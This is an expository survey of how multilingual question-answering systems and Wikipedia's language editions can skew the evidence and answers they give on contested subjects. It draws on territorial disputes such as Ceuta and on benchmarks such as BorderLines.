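# Regional and language bias in the evidence retrieved by multilingual question-answering systems

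## How a multilingual question-answering system picks its evidence

Open-domain question answering means answering a question by searching a large collection of text, without the user supplying a document. Most research systems search Wikipedia, and a multilingual system searches several of its language editions. The Spanish, Arabic and English Wikipedias have separate editors, and none is a translation of another, so the same question in two languages can bring up different text. This matters little for most subjects, but on a disputed territory or a national war, the text may come mostly from one side, and the answer may repeat that side's account.

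Ceuta is a convenient case to follow through such a system. Spain governs this city of about 84,000 people on the North African coast, next to Morocco, and both countries claim it. Spain relies on conquest, long possession and the wish of most residents to stay Spanish, while Morocco appeals to the United Nations principles of decolonisation (O'Reilly, *Ceuta and the Spanish Sovereign Territories*). In August 2026 a Moroccan minister revived the issue of "occupied cities" (Naim, *Ceuta-Melilla*, 2026), and Spain refused to discuss sovereignty (Polity, *Spain rejects discussing sovereignty of enclaves with Morocco*, 2026).

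In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) test language models on territorial disputes using questions in a fixed format, such as "Is Ceuta a territory of Spain or Morocco?" This question could mean who governs the city, which is Spain, or who has the better claim to it, which is what the two countries dispute.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks about Ceuta, the builders of a system choose which language editions of Wikipedia to cover and cut their articles into passages, short pieces that the system can search individually. In *One Question Answering Model for Many Languages with Cross-lingual Dense Passage Retrieval*, Asai, Yu and colleagues (2021) did this for 13 editions, producing 43.6 million passages of up to 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Their system, CORA, uses a neural network to turn each passage into an embedding,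 a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

A question gets a list of its own when it arrives. The retriever compares that list with the list of every stored passage, multiplying the two number by number and adding up the results:

$$s(q,p) = \langle e_q, e_p \rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{768} e_{q,i}\, e_{p,i}$$

The retriever returns the passages with the highest totals, usually a few dozen. The formula does not include language, but training can make the scores depend on it. The network learned to judge similarity from pairs of questions and passages that answer them, and in CORA's initial training data those passages were either in the question's own language or in English. Asai and colleagues noticed that a retriever with only this training often returned passages in the question's language or a similar one that did not contain enough information to answer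 it.

Many systems then add a reranker. The retriever encodes the question and each passage separately, so it can search millions of passages quickly. The reranker processes the two together and can compare each word of the question with each word of the passage, which *Multilingual Open QA on the MIA Shared Task* (2025) calls more expressive. This is far too slow to do for a whole encyclopedia, so the reranker only reorders the passages the retriever found. In *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2026), the retriever fetches 50 passages from a pool in 13 languages and the reranker keeps five. The generator, a language model, then uses the question and those five passages to write the answer. This process is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

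In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) built a smaller version for Ceuta, with no reranker. They indexed only the articles most likely to help, those on the territory and on each claimant, from the Spanish, Arabic and English editions. The retriever passes ten paragraphs to the model, which is instructed to consider both the documents and its prior knowledge and to choose one of the countries offered.

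Suppose the retriever adds a small bonus of 0.05 to the score of any passage in the question's language. The table shows invented scores for nine invented passages, with the three that the system keeps in bold.

| Passage | Relevance alone | Asked in Spanish | Asked in Arabic | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English: overview of both claims | **0.740** | 0.740 | 0.740 | **0.790** |
| Arabic: Morocco's case for decolonisation | **0.735** | 0.735 | **0.785** | 0.735 |
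| Spanish: Spain's case from long possession | **0.730** | **0.780** | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| Arabic: the city in Moroccan politics | 0.725 | 0.725 | **0.775** | 0.725 |
| Spanish: the 1995 statute of autonomy | 0.720 | **0.770** | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| English: the Portuguese conquest of 1415 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.715 | **0.765** |
| Spanish: the city's seats in parliament | 0.710 | **0.760** | 0.710 | 0.710 |
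| English: the city walls | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.705 | **0.755** |
| Arabic: the city before 1415 | 0.700 | 0.700 | **0.750** | 0.700 |

When passages are ranked on relevance alone, each edition supplies one of the three selected. With the language bonus, which is about seven per cent of a typical score in this example, all three places go to passages in the language of the question, whichever language that is. For a question in Arabic, the system then selects a paragraph on the medieval city, the least relevant of the nine passages, and leaves out the English overview of both claims. The generator normally receives only the selected passages, so its input doesn't show how close the scores were.

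The bonus lifts a passage only above those that score less than 0.05 higher, and a system that kept all nine passages would lose nothing. The damage it does depends on how many passages the system keeps and how much passable text the edition has on the subject.

Retrievers differ widely in how large a bonus they give documents in the query language. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) reports that multilingual-E5, a good cross-lingual retriever by other measures, is biased towards the query language almost as strongly as BM25, which matches keywords and so finds few matches across languages. Nomic, another embedding model, drew almost evenly on every language. The bonus is therefore not inherent in embedding search, and the paper suggests training objectives as the likely cause. There is no direct figure for Spanish against Arabic, but *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) found the same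 bias when Arabic and English documents shared one collection.

### Where one region can come to dominate

A system can lose one side of the Ceuta dispute when its builders choose the editions to index, when the retriever scores the passages, when the reranker cuts the list, or when the generator writes the answer. Each later stage can select only from what the previous stage kept.

Indexing gets the least attention of the four, perhaps because it seems routine. *MIA 2022 Shared Task* (Asai, Longpre and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition whose passage collection had 18.0 million passages from English Wikipedia, 5.7 million from Spanish, 1.3 million from Arabic and none from some other languages. The organisers added Tamil as a surprise language two weeks before the deadline, and most systems scored near zero on it. One system reached 20.8 on F1, which measures word overlap with the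 reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. It had also indexed Tamil Wikipedia, which the organisers say partly explains its lead.

When a system has no passages in the language of a question, it may retrieve passages in a neighbouring country's language. CORA had no Khmer passages to search, and 58.1% of what it retrieved for Khmer questions was in Thai. The test questions were general, but Cambodia and Thailand dispute parts of their border, and a Khmer speaker who asked such a system about the border could well get the Thai account.

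At the retrieval stage, 62.7% of the passages CORA found for Spanish questions were in Spanish and 64.0% of those for Russian questions were in Russian, but only 18.9% of those for Korean questions were in Korean. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) also reports near-maximum preference scores for English passages, whatever the query language. None of these shares proves a preference by itself, since the best evidence may have been in those languages. The reranker can add its own bias, and Wang and colleagues find that current rerankers favour English and the query language.

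The generator also draws on what it learned in training. In an example from Li and colleagues' 2023 paper, a model asked without retrieval which country Ceuta belongs to answers "Spain" in Spanish and English and "Morocco" in Arabic. When the generator does receive passages, its use of them does not necessarily follow the retriever's scores. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) measures how much closer a question's embedding lies to a document in its own language than to one in another language, and finds that a larger gap does not reliably make the generator more likely to cite the same-language document. Removing the retriever's same-language bonus may therefore leave the generator's own biases unchanged.

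In all four points, language is only a rough stand-in for region. People across Latin America edit the Spanish Wikipedia, and the Arabic one has editors well beyond Morocco. Li and colleagues assign each country its majority language and acknowledge that this is a simplification.

### Three meanings of bias

Papers in this field use "bias" to mean a preference for a language, the dominance of one viewpoint among the passages, or answers that diverge between languages. These meanings are easy to confuse, but you can infer little about the others from a measurement of one.

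Language preference means that the system favours passages in one language over equally useful passages in others. Suppose the Spanish question about Ceuta brings back three Spanish passages, and each sets out both countries' claims fairly. Every passage is in the preferred language, but neither country's view dominates, so the preference need not change the answer.

A viewpoint dominates when most of the retrieved passages support one party or come from its side, whatever language they are in. *Investigating Information Inconsistency in Multilingual Open-domain Question Answering* (Palta, An and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about the governor of the state of Punjab. All the retrieved passages concerned Pakistan or Afghanistan, although India also has a Punjab. Counting languages would not have revealed this skew, because the passages were in several languages.

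When one side dominates the retrieved passages, a model's answers in different languages can agree as a result. Li and colleagues found that a model that had leaned towards Russia on Crimea switched consistently to Ukraine when given the retrieved passages, which largely favoured Ukraine. A score for consistency across languages counts that as an improvement, and would do the same if the passages had all favoured Russia.

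Answers can also differ when the evidence is the same. In the same study, the system retrieved the same neutral English passage for questions about the Spratly Islands asked in Vietnamese and in Chinese. The model named Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese and China when asked in Chinese.

Answers often diverge across languages even when the language editions do not state different facts. Palta and colleagues took 146 questions for which the retriever had found the correct answer in passages of at least two languages, and got inconsistent answers on 66 of them. When they checked the errors by hand, only three questions involved editions that stated different facts. Requiring the same correct answer in both languages made such conflicts harder to find. But when they dropped this requirement and took the top passage in each language, nearly every question produced inconsistent answers, and still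 only four involved conflicting facts. Most of the passages did not contain an answer. The study used components from 2022, and newer ones presumably fail less often, but a divergent answer is weak evidence that editions disagree until someone has read the passages.

Answers can also reasonably differ by language. Palta and colleagues asked a search engine how old one must be to drink, and got 21 in English and usually 16 in Chinese, each reasonable for its likely reader. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) separates objective questions, such as what jaundice is, which should get the same answer everywhere, from culturally sensitive ones, such as who assists in childbirth. Questions about Ceuta fall into both groups. Who governs it is an objective question, so a system that answers "Morocco" in Arabic is wrong.

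### Benchmarks for questions with one right answer

Researchers built multilingual question answering because Wikipedia is small in most languages, and speakers of those languages ask questions it cannot answer. Earlier competitions at the CLEF evaluation forum, held from 2003 to 2008, offered about 200 test questions per language and specified in advance which language the answer would be in.

Asai, Kasai and colleagues (2020), in *XOR QA*, did not assume that a question could be answered from Wikipedia in the language it was asked in. They took questions from native speakers of seven languages, including Arabic, Bengali and Korean, that had no answer in the speaker's own edition. Professional translators translated these into English, and annotators searched English Wikipedia for answers. Adding English Wikipedia raised the share of answerable questions from 50% to 72% overall, and from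 42% to 82% in Bengali. A typical newly answerable question, asked in Korean, was who was prime minister of France in 1993, on which Korean Wikipedia had no information. One of their baseline systems searches the user's own edition first and turns to English only if it finds no answer. Because such a system never compares the two editions, it cannot detect disagreements between them.

CORA replaced this fallback with a single retriever over all 13 editions. To get more training examples, CORA follows Wikipedia's links from an English article to the articles on the same subject in other languages, and has its generator answer the question from each passage. If the result matches the known answer, the passage becomes a positive example. If not, it becomes a negative one, and the retriever learns to score such passages lower. This is a sensible way to discard irrelevant text about a film or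 a footballer, but on contested subjects it also treats a passage as a negative example when its answer differs because its editors disagree.

The MIA 2022 shared task scaled this up to 16 languages and about 40 million passages. Four teams entered, and the best system scored 32.2 F1, 4.5 points above the organisers' baseline. The organisers acknowledge that articles in different languages have inconsistent contents, so a question can have many possible answers. Citing Palta and colleagues, they note that the data include only one reference answer per question, so the scoring can penalise correct answers. In their error analysis, systems that gave the temperature at the centre of the earth in Fahrenheit or Kelvin got zero because the reference answer was 6000 °C. If the reference answer for Ceuta were "Spain", an answer that reported both claims would also lose most of its marks.

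Half of the MIA score came from MKQA, a benchmark that later studies of language preference still use. To build MKQA, Longpre, Lu and Daiber (2020) sampled 10,000 real English search questions and had people translate them into 25 other languages and dialects. Because every language has the same questions and answers, a researcher can change the query language and hold everything else fixed. Wang and colleagues, for instance, use about 2,700 of the questions.

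The features that make MKQA good for comparison also tend to exclude disputed questions. Its questions are ones English speakers typed into a search engine, such as who produces the most pistachios or when a film came out. Five annotators looked up each answer on the web, and an answer entered the set if at least two gave it. An expert settled the rest. Longpre and colleagues wanted questions whose answers do not change with place or culture, and when they checked about 1% of the data, fewer than 4% of answers did. Many of these exceptions are trivial, such as a television show that has eight seasons in English and five in German.

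The set includes the question "Is northern ireland a part of great britain". In their review of answer quality, Longpre and colleagues list it as an annotation issue because it is an example of a question with ambiguous answers.

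## What differs between Wikipedia's language editions on contested subjects

The Wikipedia editions that these systems search can give different accounts of the same contested subject. Volunteers have started 364 language editions since 2001, and 348 were active in December 2026. The English edition has 7.3 million articles and about 252,000 active users, while the Māori edition has 8,069 articles and 17 active users. Editions also differ in size where two countries disagree. Morocco claims the Spanish city of Ceuta, for example, and the Spanish edition (2.2 million articles) has more than six times as many active users as the Arabic one (1.3 million). The Tatar edition has about 710,000 articles, almost as many as the Turkish edition, but only 106 active users compared with nearly 4,000, presumably because programs created many of its articles.

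In early research on these differences, Hecht and Gergle (2010) found that editors tend to write about places near them, and Massa and Scrinzi (2012) presented Manypedia, a website that showed two editions' articles on the same subject side by side, with machine translation. Most later studies either count what each edition covers or compare how the editions describe the same thing.

### One neutrality policy, many groups of editors

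Every edition has a "Neutral Point of View" policy, which asks editors to present conflicting views fairly. But each edition's own editors apply the policy, and *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) points out that they often cite local sources. Every sentence in an article can therefore follow the policy while the article as a whole favors one side, because all its sources come from one national tradition. A program that checks for loaded words would not detect this kind of bias.

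How an edition is governed also matters. *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) cites work by Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024) on the Croatian Wikipedia, where a small group held most of the administrative power and editors rewrote history along nationalist lines for a long time. The Serbian edition, which is in a very similar language but had power more widely spread, had no comparable distortions. An edition's language alone is therefore not enough to predict its slant.

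### Srebrenica in Dutch and in English

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces took the town of Srebrenica, which a few hundred lightly armed Dutch soldiers were protecting for the United Nations, and killed about 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. *Srebrenica and the Dutch Wikipedia* (Van der Kruk, 2011) compared several editions' articles on these events as they stood in December 2010. Most had "massacre" in the title, but the Bosnian article had "genocide" and the Dutch one had "fall".

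| | Dutch article | English article |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The fall of Srebrenica | Srebrenica massacre |
| Length | 1,918 words | 22,698 words |
| Main subject | Diplomatic and military events around the fall of the town | The plan, the deportations and the mass executions |
| On the Dutch role | Why air support did not come | Also accusations of Dutch complicity from former UN employees |

Dutch articles are generally shorter than English ones, so van der Kruk also compared articles on three other genocides. The Dutch articles on the Holocaust, Rwanda and the Armenian genocide were 20% to 29% as long as the English ones, compared with 8% for Srebrenica. Length is a poor guide to content, and the Dutch Srebrenica article did have a section on who was responsible and a paragraph on the lawsuits against the UN and the Dutch state. But its most frequent words were largely military and included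 no Dutch word for "massacre".

Rogers and Sendijarevic (2012), in *Neutral or National Point of View?*, also compared the articles' editors, references and discussion pages. They traced the Bosnian, Dutch and Serbian viewpoints to separate groups of editors, each with its own references. Editors from these editions also work on the English article, which is therefore in constant dispute, and the Serbian side often calls it western. Editors of the Serbo-Croatian edition, which exists alongside the Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian ones, try to unite the Bosnian and Serbian views. A system that treats the English article as neutral is therefore retrieving the current version of a disputed text, though one to which several sides contribute.

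*Wikipedia and Culture of Remembrance* compares the titles of war-crime articles in the Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian editions. The titles are fairly similar for the Second World War, in which, according to the paper, the three nations fought a common struggle. For the wars of the 1990s, which these nations fought against each other, the titles are much less alike and sometimes contradict each other.

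These differences affect a retrieval system in three ways. If two editions differ only in framing, as with "fall" and "massacre", both contain a passage that answers the question, and the answer tends to take its wording from whichever passage the system selects. If they contradict each other on a fact, such as the number of dead, both contain an answer, but only a search of both can reveal the conflict. An omission is harder to deal with because the edition has no relevant passage to retrieve. A search of the 2010 Dutch article for the accusations of complicity would probably have returned paragraphs about air support instead.

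### Framing: wars and persuasive language

Oeberst and colleagues (2020) compared articles on 35 conflicts between groups and found that each edition presented its own side as less immoral and less responsible than the other. Xia and Gomez-Zara found that whether editors also present their own side as stronger depends on the edition.

One study collected 16,058 articles from 20 editions on 2,542 battles, drawn from 158 wars since 1900 in which the opposing sides had no official language in common. It translated the articles into English, extracted who did what to whom, and scored each verb for the power and agency it implies. In "Jack trapped Alice", for example, the verb gives Jack more of both than Alice. The study then compared the average scores of an edition's own side and the enemy in the same battle.

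The Japanese, Hebrew and Russian articles portrayed their own side with more power and agency, and the English articles portrayed theirs with more agency. The Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese articles portrayed their own side with less of both. In these three editions, passages where their own side scored high typically used the verbs "resist" and "defend", and passages where it scored low described failure. The Chinese and Spanish articles showed no clear pattern.

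Much of this difference between editions could reflect who won the battles. Japan's side won 61% of its battles in the sample and the Arabic-speaking side won 31%. Across the 20 editions, the win rate correlated at 0.95 with the gap in power. Differences remained after the researchers allowed for each battle's outcome and for editing behaviour. On a scale where a single verb scores from −1 to +1, the gap in favour of one's own side was 0.34 larger in Japanese than in English, and 0.26 smaller in Arabic than in English. However, language, outcome and editing together explained only about 16% of the variation between articles, so the language of a single article is a poor guide to how it treats the two sides.

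Persuasive wording is another measure of framing. *Uncovering Differences in Persuasive Language in Russian versus English Wikipedia* (Li, Panasyuk and Callison-Burch, 2024) compares Russian and English articles on 22,046 subjects, selected because the articles link to Russian state-sponsored news sites. GPT-4 answered 12 true-or-false questions about each paragraph, such as whether it contains emotionally charged words, and then copied out the relevant phrases. An article's score is roughly the share of its words in those phrases.

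The average was 0.137 in English and 0.116 in Russian. English articles were thus slightly more persuasive, but the difference is only about a ninth of a standard deviation, which is small. The differences on individual subjects were much larger:

| Subject | Russian article | English article |
|---|---|---|
| Russian occupation of Kherson Oblast | 0.953 | 0.651 |
| Disinformation in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine | 0.911 | 0.819 |
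| Armenian genocide denial | 0.618 | 0.857 |
| Israeli–Palestinian violence of 2015–2016 | 0.448 | 0.863 |

When the researchers ranked all subjects by score, the Russian and English rankings had a similarity of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rankings from the Russian articles and from their English translations had a similarity of 0.85, so the language in which the articles were tested accounts for little of the difference.

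The scores are hard to take literally. The article on the environmental impact of the invasion of Ukraine scored 0.98 in both languages, which would mean that nearly every word of it is persuasive. In an article about a museum fire in Brazil, the flagged words included "fire" and "destroyed". The method evidently detects grim subject matter as well as slanted writing. Comparing two articles on the same subject only partly solves this problem, since one edition may include more grim detail.

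### Separate sources and conflicting accounts

Creanga and colleagues examined the evidence that editors cite for three events on which Romanian tradition conflicts with a neighbour's, using the Romanian, Hungarian, Russian, Turkish and English editions. For the Battle of Posada in 1330, between Wallachia and Hungary, they extracted all 119 citations from the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles as of February 2026. Only two sources appeared in more than one edition.

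The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro then classified each citation by which side it supported, based on the surrounding text. Two human annotators checked all the Hungarian citations and half of the others, and their labels mostly matched the model's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). In the Romanian article, 91% of citations were pro-Romanian and 2% pro-Hungarian. The English article leaned the same way, with 32% pro-Romanian and none pro-Hungarian. The Hungarian article was balanced, with 23% pro-Romanian and 25% pro-Hungarian. These percentages fit totals of 45 Romanian, 22 English and 52 Hungarian citations, so the samples are small, and all concern a single medieval battle.

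Language explains part of the separation, since Romanian editors naturally read Romanian historians. Whatever the cause, a retrieval system that searches only the Romanian edition gets passages that rest almost entirely on one historical tradition, and retrieving more of them doesn't help. The Hungarian article represented both sides about equally, even though Hungary was the other party to the battle.

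Accounts from separate sources can differ without contradicting each other. For example, a Romanian account of the Night Attack of 1462, when Vlad the Impaler raided an Ottoman camp, describes a victory, while a Turkish account describes a failed assassination. Both could be true of the same night. Creanga and colleagues illustrate a true contradiction with a casualty figure of 15,000 in one source and 1,500 in another, but they do not count how often such contradictions occur. Palta and colleagues checked by hand and found very few, but most of their questions were not about disputed history.

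Accounts also change over time. Creanga and colleagues used a model to score 29 versions of articles from 2005 to 2024 on how strongly they supported the Romanian view. On Bessarabia, which the Soviet Union took from Romania in 1940, the Romanian article fell from 76 out of 100 in 2010 to 55 in 2024. The Russian article had moved between 30 and 65 and then rose to 72, which would make it more pro-Romanian than the Romanian one. This comparison is shaky because the Romanian article covers the region while the Russian one covers the events of 1940, and because the scores come from the model's confidence in its own labels. Still, a Wikipedia index holds the text from one date, so a system built on the 2020 text could retrieve a noticeably different Russian account from one built on the 2024 text.

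### What an edition leaves out

The Romanian article on Bessarabia also gives considerable space to Soviet deportations, while the Russian one barely mentioned them for two decades and still covered them only slightly in 2024. Both articles now mention the Molotov–Ribbentrop Pact, the 1939 German–Soviet agreement that preceded the Soviet takeover. A system searching only the Russian article would find good evidence on the pact but almost none on the deportations.

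Omissions can also be selective. Samir and colleagues (2024) split about 2,700 biographies of LGBT people in English, French and Russian into individual facts and matched them across editions. Many facts were missing from at least one edition, and the Russian articles included a disproportionate number of the unfavourable ones. Each of those facts may be correct, so fact-checking the retrieved passages would not reveal the slant.

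Often an edition has no article on a subject at all. In *WikiOriginQA*, Haneda, Kishinami and colleagues (2026) assume that knowledge specific to a culture appears first in its own language, so they treat the Wikipedia edition that first created an article on a subject as that subject's origin. More than 800,000 subjects had their first article in Japanese, equal to over half the number of articles in the Japanese edition, and more than 300,000 had theirs in Ukrainian.

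From samples of 1,000 subjects per language they had GPT-5 write questions and kept only those that passed a strict quality filter, between 26 and 120 per language. Few of the subjects had an English article:

| Language of first article | Questions | Subject also has an English article |
|---|---|---|
| Slovak | 45 | 31.1% |
| Afrikaans | 81 | 29.6% |
| Japanese | 108 | 17.6% |
| Georgian | 61 | 13.1% |
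| Ukrainian | 41 | 7.3% |

The Ukrainian figure represents three questions, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that all are below a third. The method also traces whole articles rather than single facts, and an English article on a broader subject could still contain the answer. Creation dates are a reasonable guide to origin, since 96 of the 108 Japanese questions concerned Japan, but missing links between editions cause some errors. For instance, the method traced the Luxembourg article to the Pashto edition.

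Haneda and colleagues also tested language models on the questions without retrieval. A manual check confirmed that 63 of GPT-5's 108 answers on the Japanese subjects were wrong. Models tended to do better on subjects with an English article, although those subjects may also be easier. Retrieval could therefore help a lot on local subjects, but only if system builders index the local-language edition of Wikipedia.

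Some places have little coverage in any language edition. The Oxford Internet Institute found in 2011 that 84% of Wikipedia articles tagged with a location were about Europe or North America, and that Antarctica had more entries than any country in Africa or South America. The editions have grown since then, but growth alone may not fix the imbalance. A 2015 paper from the same institute found that contributors in low-income countries wrote more about high-income countries than about their own.

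A small edition may also consist partly of text from other editions. In *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, Chen (2026) found usable Swahili articles on only 106 of 150 general concepts, and about 42% of those articles appeared to come from bots or Wikipedia's translation tool. A Swahili passage retrieved by a system may therefore be a translation of an English account, yet measuring diversity by the number of languages retrieved would still count it as a different perspective.

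### Subjects on which the editions agree

Most of these studies deliberately focused on wars, genocides and articles linked to state media, where problems were likely. Xia and Gomez-Zara compared editions whose communities had taken no part in a war and found that their accounts had similar structures, with similarity scores between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not calculate these scores for the participants' editions, so the two groups cannot be compared on this measure. They also found no significant difference between the treatment of allies and of enemies, which suggests that the distortion is mostly limited to a community's own side. A third country's edition may therefore be a good source on a war between two others.

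Chen's broader study compares the opening sections of articles in 20 language editions, covering 30 concepts each from religion, politics, popular culture, and science and technology. It uses a multilingual encoder called LaBSE to turn each text into an embedding, and measures the difference between two texts by the distance between their embeddings. Raw distances are misleading, though, because the encoder matches some pairs of languages better than others. For 30 largely culture-free concepts, such as chemical elements, numbers and colours, the average distance was 0.107 between Persian and Indonesian but 0.389 between Hindi and Chinese.

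Chen therefore subtracts this baseline. For a concept $c$ in languages $i$ and $j$, with raw distance $d$ and baseline $b$, the calibrated distance is

$$e(c,i,j) = d(c,i,j) - b(i,j)$$

If the Hindi and Chinese articles on a concept were 0.400 apart, the calibrated distance would be only 0.011. The calibrated distance is positive when two editions differ more on the concept than on subjects such as chemical elements, and negative when they differ less. Chen repeated the analysis with two other encoders, MPNet and CMLM. Asterisks mark averages that differ significantly from zero.

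| Domain | LaBSE | MPNet | CMLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | +0.034* | +0.010 | +0.004 |
| Politics | +0.005 | −0.026* | −0.042* |
| Popular culture | −0.009 | −0.019 | −0.041* |
| Science and technology | −0.024* | −0.032* | −0.063* |

With all three encoders, the language editions diverge most on religion and least on science, which is always below the baseline. The divergence on religion is less certain than the paper's title suggests, because it is significant with only one encoder. On politics as a whole, the editions do not diverge with any encoder. With LaBSE, they diverge on "censorship" (+0.108) and "refugee" (+0.057), but "democracy" (−0.068) is among the concepts on which they are most alike, close to "evolution" (−0.072).

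These effects are also small compared with the effect of writing articles independently. The average baseline distance was 0.215 for Wikipedia articles and 0.062 for professional translations of identical text, so different authors' choices of what to write about copper or the colour blue add far more distance than religion does. The measure cannot separate disagreement from a difference in emphasis, and Chen did not check it against human judgement. The concepts are also general, so agreement on "democracy" is weak evidence of agreement on a specific border or battle.

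Even on contested subjects, many passages take no side. An article on a disputed town also covers its climate, football club and bus routes. Li, Luo and colleagues labelled the viewpoints of passages retrieved for territorial disputes and found that many of those in a claimant's language supported neither side.

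## Territorial disputes asked in 49 languages

Territorial disputes are a good way to check whether differences between editions affect the answers, because rival claims exclude each other and the countries that make them often have different languages. The main dataset is BorderLines, which Li and colleagues built from English Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes as of May 2023. They kept 251 territories that at least two countries currently claim and left out disputes over water. The list shows a single country in control of 161 of these territories and no clear controller for the other 90.

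Each territory has one question in English and one in the majority language of each claimant, which makes about 720 questions in 49 languages. Li and colleagues worried that machine-translating whole questions might introduce bias, so they used Google Translate to translate the template "Is XX a territory of YY or ZZ?" once per language and the names separately, then put the names into the template. This keeps the wording the same for every dispute in a language, but it causes some grammatical errors where names change their endings.

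The model has to pick one of the claimants and is instructed to avoid "Unknown", even for the 90 territories where that may be the most accurate answer.

### Three scores and an invented island

Take an invented island, Velm, which Ostria governs and Karland also claims. A researcher asks in Ostrian, Karlandic and English which country it belongs to. Every score starts by comparing two countries, $a$ and $b$:

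$$\mathrm{CS}(a,b)=\begin{cases}100 & \text{if } a=b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Li and colleagues call this a concurrence score and avoid the word "accuracy" because the territories are in dispute. Let $k$ be the country that Wikipedia lists as in control. Factuality uses only the answer in English:

$$\text{Factuality}=\mathrm{CS}(k,\,c_{\text{English}})$$

Consistency ignores $k$ and compares each of the $n$ answers with every other one:

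$$\text{Consistency}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{CS}(c_i,c_j)$$

Geopolitical bias needs two figures. Con is the score of the answer in the controlling country's language, and Non is the average score of the answers in the $m$ other claimants' languages:

$$\text{Con}=\mathrm{CS}(k,\,c_{\text{controller}}),\qquad \text{Non}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{CS}(k,\,c_j),\qquad \text{Bias}=100\times\frac{\text{Con}-\text{Non}}{\text{Non}}$$

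Here are four ways a model might answer about Velm:

| In Ostrian | In Karlandic | In English | Factuality | Consistency | Con | Non |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostria | Karland | Ostria | 100 | 33.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Ostria | Ostria | Ostria | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Karland | Karland | Karland | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Karland | Ostria | Ostria | 100 | 33.3 | 0 | 100 |

In the top row, each side is told that the island is its own, which is the pattern that worries researchers. One pair of answers out of three agrees, so consistency is 33.3. Bias is undefined here because the formula divides by zero. The published bias scores avoid this problem by averaging Con and Non over all territories before dividing. If the dataset held just two islands, one answered as in the top row and one as in the row below it, Con would average 100 and Non 50, giving a bias of 100.

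A model that names Karland in every language is perfectly consistent, even though it is wrong about who governs Velm. In the last row, the model gives speakers of each side's language the other side's claim, so the bias score is negative.

The lowest possible consistency score is 33.3, not 0, because with two countries and three questions, at least two answers must agree. Random guessing on the real dataset would score 43.5.

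### What models answer from memory

Without retrieval, GPT-4 named the controlling country for 76.9% of territories when asked in that country's language and 63.2% when asked in another claimant's language, giving it a bias score of 21.6. Its consistency score was 70.8 overall and 65.6 on territories with no clear controller. The smallest model tested, BLOOM with 560 million parameters, had a bias score of 115.0.

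A low bias score can result from poor accuracy, though. The 13-billion-parameter mT5 had a bias of only 2.2, but it named the country in control about 49% of the time whichever claimant's language was used, which is not much better than guessing.

Li and colleagues then changed GPT-4's instructions, in English, and left the questions as they were:

| Added instruction | Factuality | Consistency | Bias |
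|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 70.8 | 21.6 |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 80.1 | 72.3 | 10.2 |
| Answer as a citizen of the claimant country | 80.1 | 63.7 | 33.8 |
| Reason from the territory's religion and language | 70.8 | 76.3 | 21.5 |

Instructing the model to act as a peacekeeper halved the bias overall, but not in every dispute. For Crimea, the answers in Russian and Ukrainian had differed, and with the instruction both named Ukraine. For Taiwan, the instruction made the answers in simplified and traditional Chinese differ. Without it, GPT-4 named the Republic of China in both, but with it, GPT-4 named the People's Republic of China in simplified Chinese.

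Reasoning from religion and language gave the most consistent and the least factual answers of the four. The Golan Heights, which Israel controls and most countries regard as Syrian, has a population split about evenly between Israelis and Arabs. In Hebrew, GPT-4 cited Judaism and the Hebrew language to conclude that the territory belongs to Israel. In Arabic, it cited Islam and the Arabic language to conclude that it belongs to Syria, although most of the Arabs there are Druze.

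### Adding passages from Wikipedia

BordIRLines, which Li and colleagues published in its final version in July 2025, adds retrieval to these questions. The retriever picks ten paragraphs from only the Wikipedia articles on the territory and its claimants, which is much easier than searching a whole encyclopedia. The index would therefore exclude a separate article on the history of a dispute, which is often where Wikipedia sets out the claims most fully.

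The retrievers drew on 14,934 paragraphs from 905 articles. Of these paragraphs, 6,018 were in English, 940 in Arabic and 409 in Spanish. Only eight, all from one article, were in Tigrinya, which the dataset needs for three territories, so the retrievers could not fill all ten places for a Tigrinya question from the Tigrinya edition.

The study compares answers without retrieval to answers under five retrieval modes. For a question about Ceuta in Spanish they work like this:

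| Mode | Editions searched for the Spanish question |
|---|---|
| Single-language | Spanish |
| Query language plus English | Spanish and English |
| Pooled | Spanish, Arabic and English |
| English only | English |
| Swapped | A language other than the question's, such as Arabic |

For English questions, the single-language, plus-English and English-only modes are all the same search. This matters for the factuality score, which uses only the English questions.

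### Which passages came back

Pooling gives the retriever access to every side's edition but doesn't guarantee that it will use them all. With OpenAI's embeddings, a passage in the query language was 1.29 times as likely to be retrieved as one in another language, and with the open-source M3 retriever it was 1.64 times as likely. If a pool held equal numbers of passages in three languages, those ratios would give the query language about 39% and 45% of the places, compared with 33% in an even draw. This skew is fairly mild, and part of it could be justified, because the ratios don't account for how useful the passages were.

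When the question was in English, however, 93.9% of the passages were in English too, even though the retriever could choose from the editions of all the claimants. A person who asks about Ceuta in English therefore gets nearly the same evidence whether or not the system pools its sources. To change that, the system would need an extra rule, such as reserving a fixed share of the retrieved passages for each language. The choice of retriever also matters, since OpenAI's embeddings returned 1.7 times as many English passages as M3 across all the questions.

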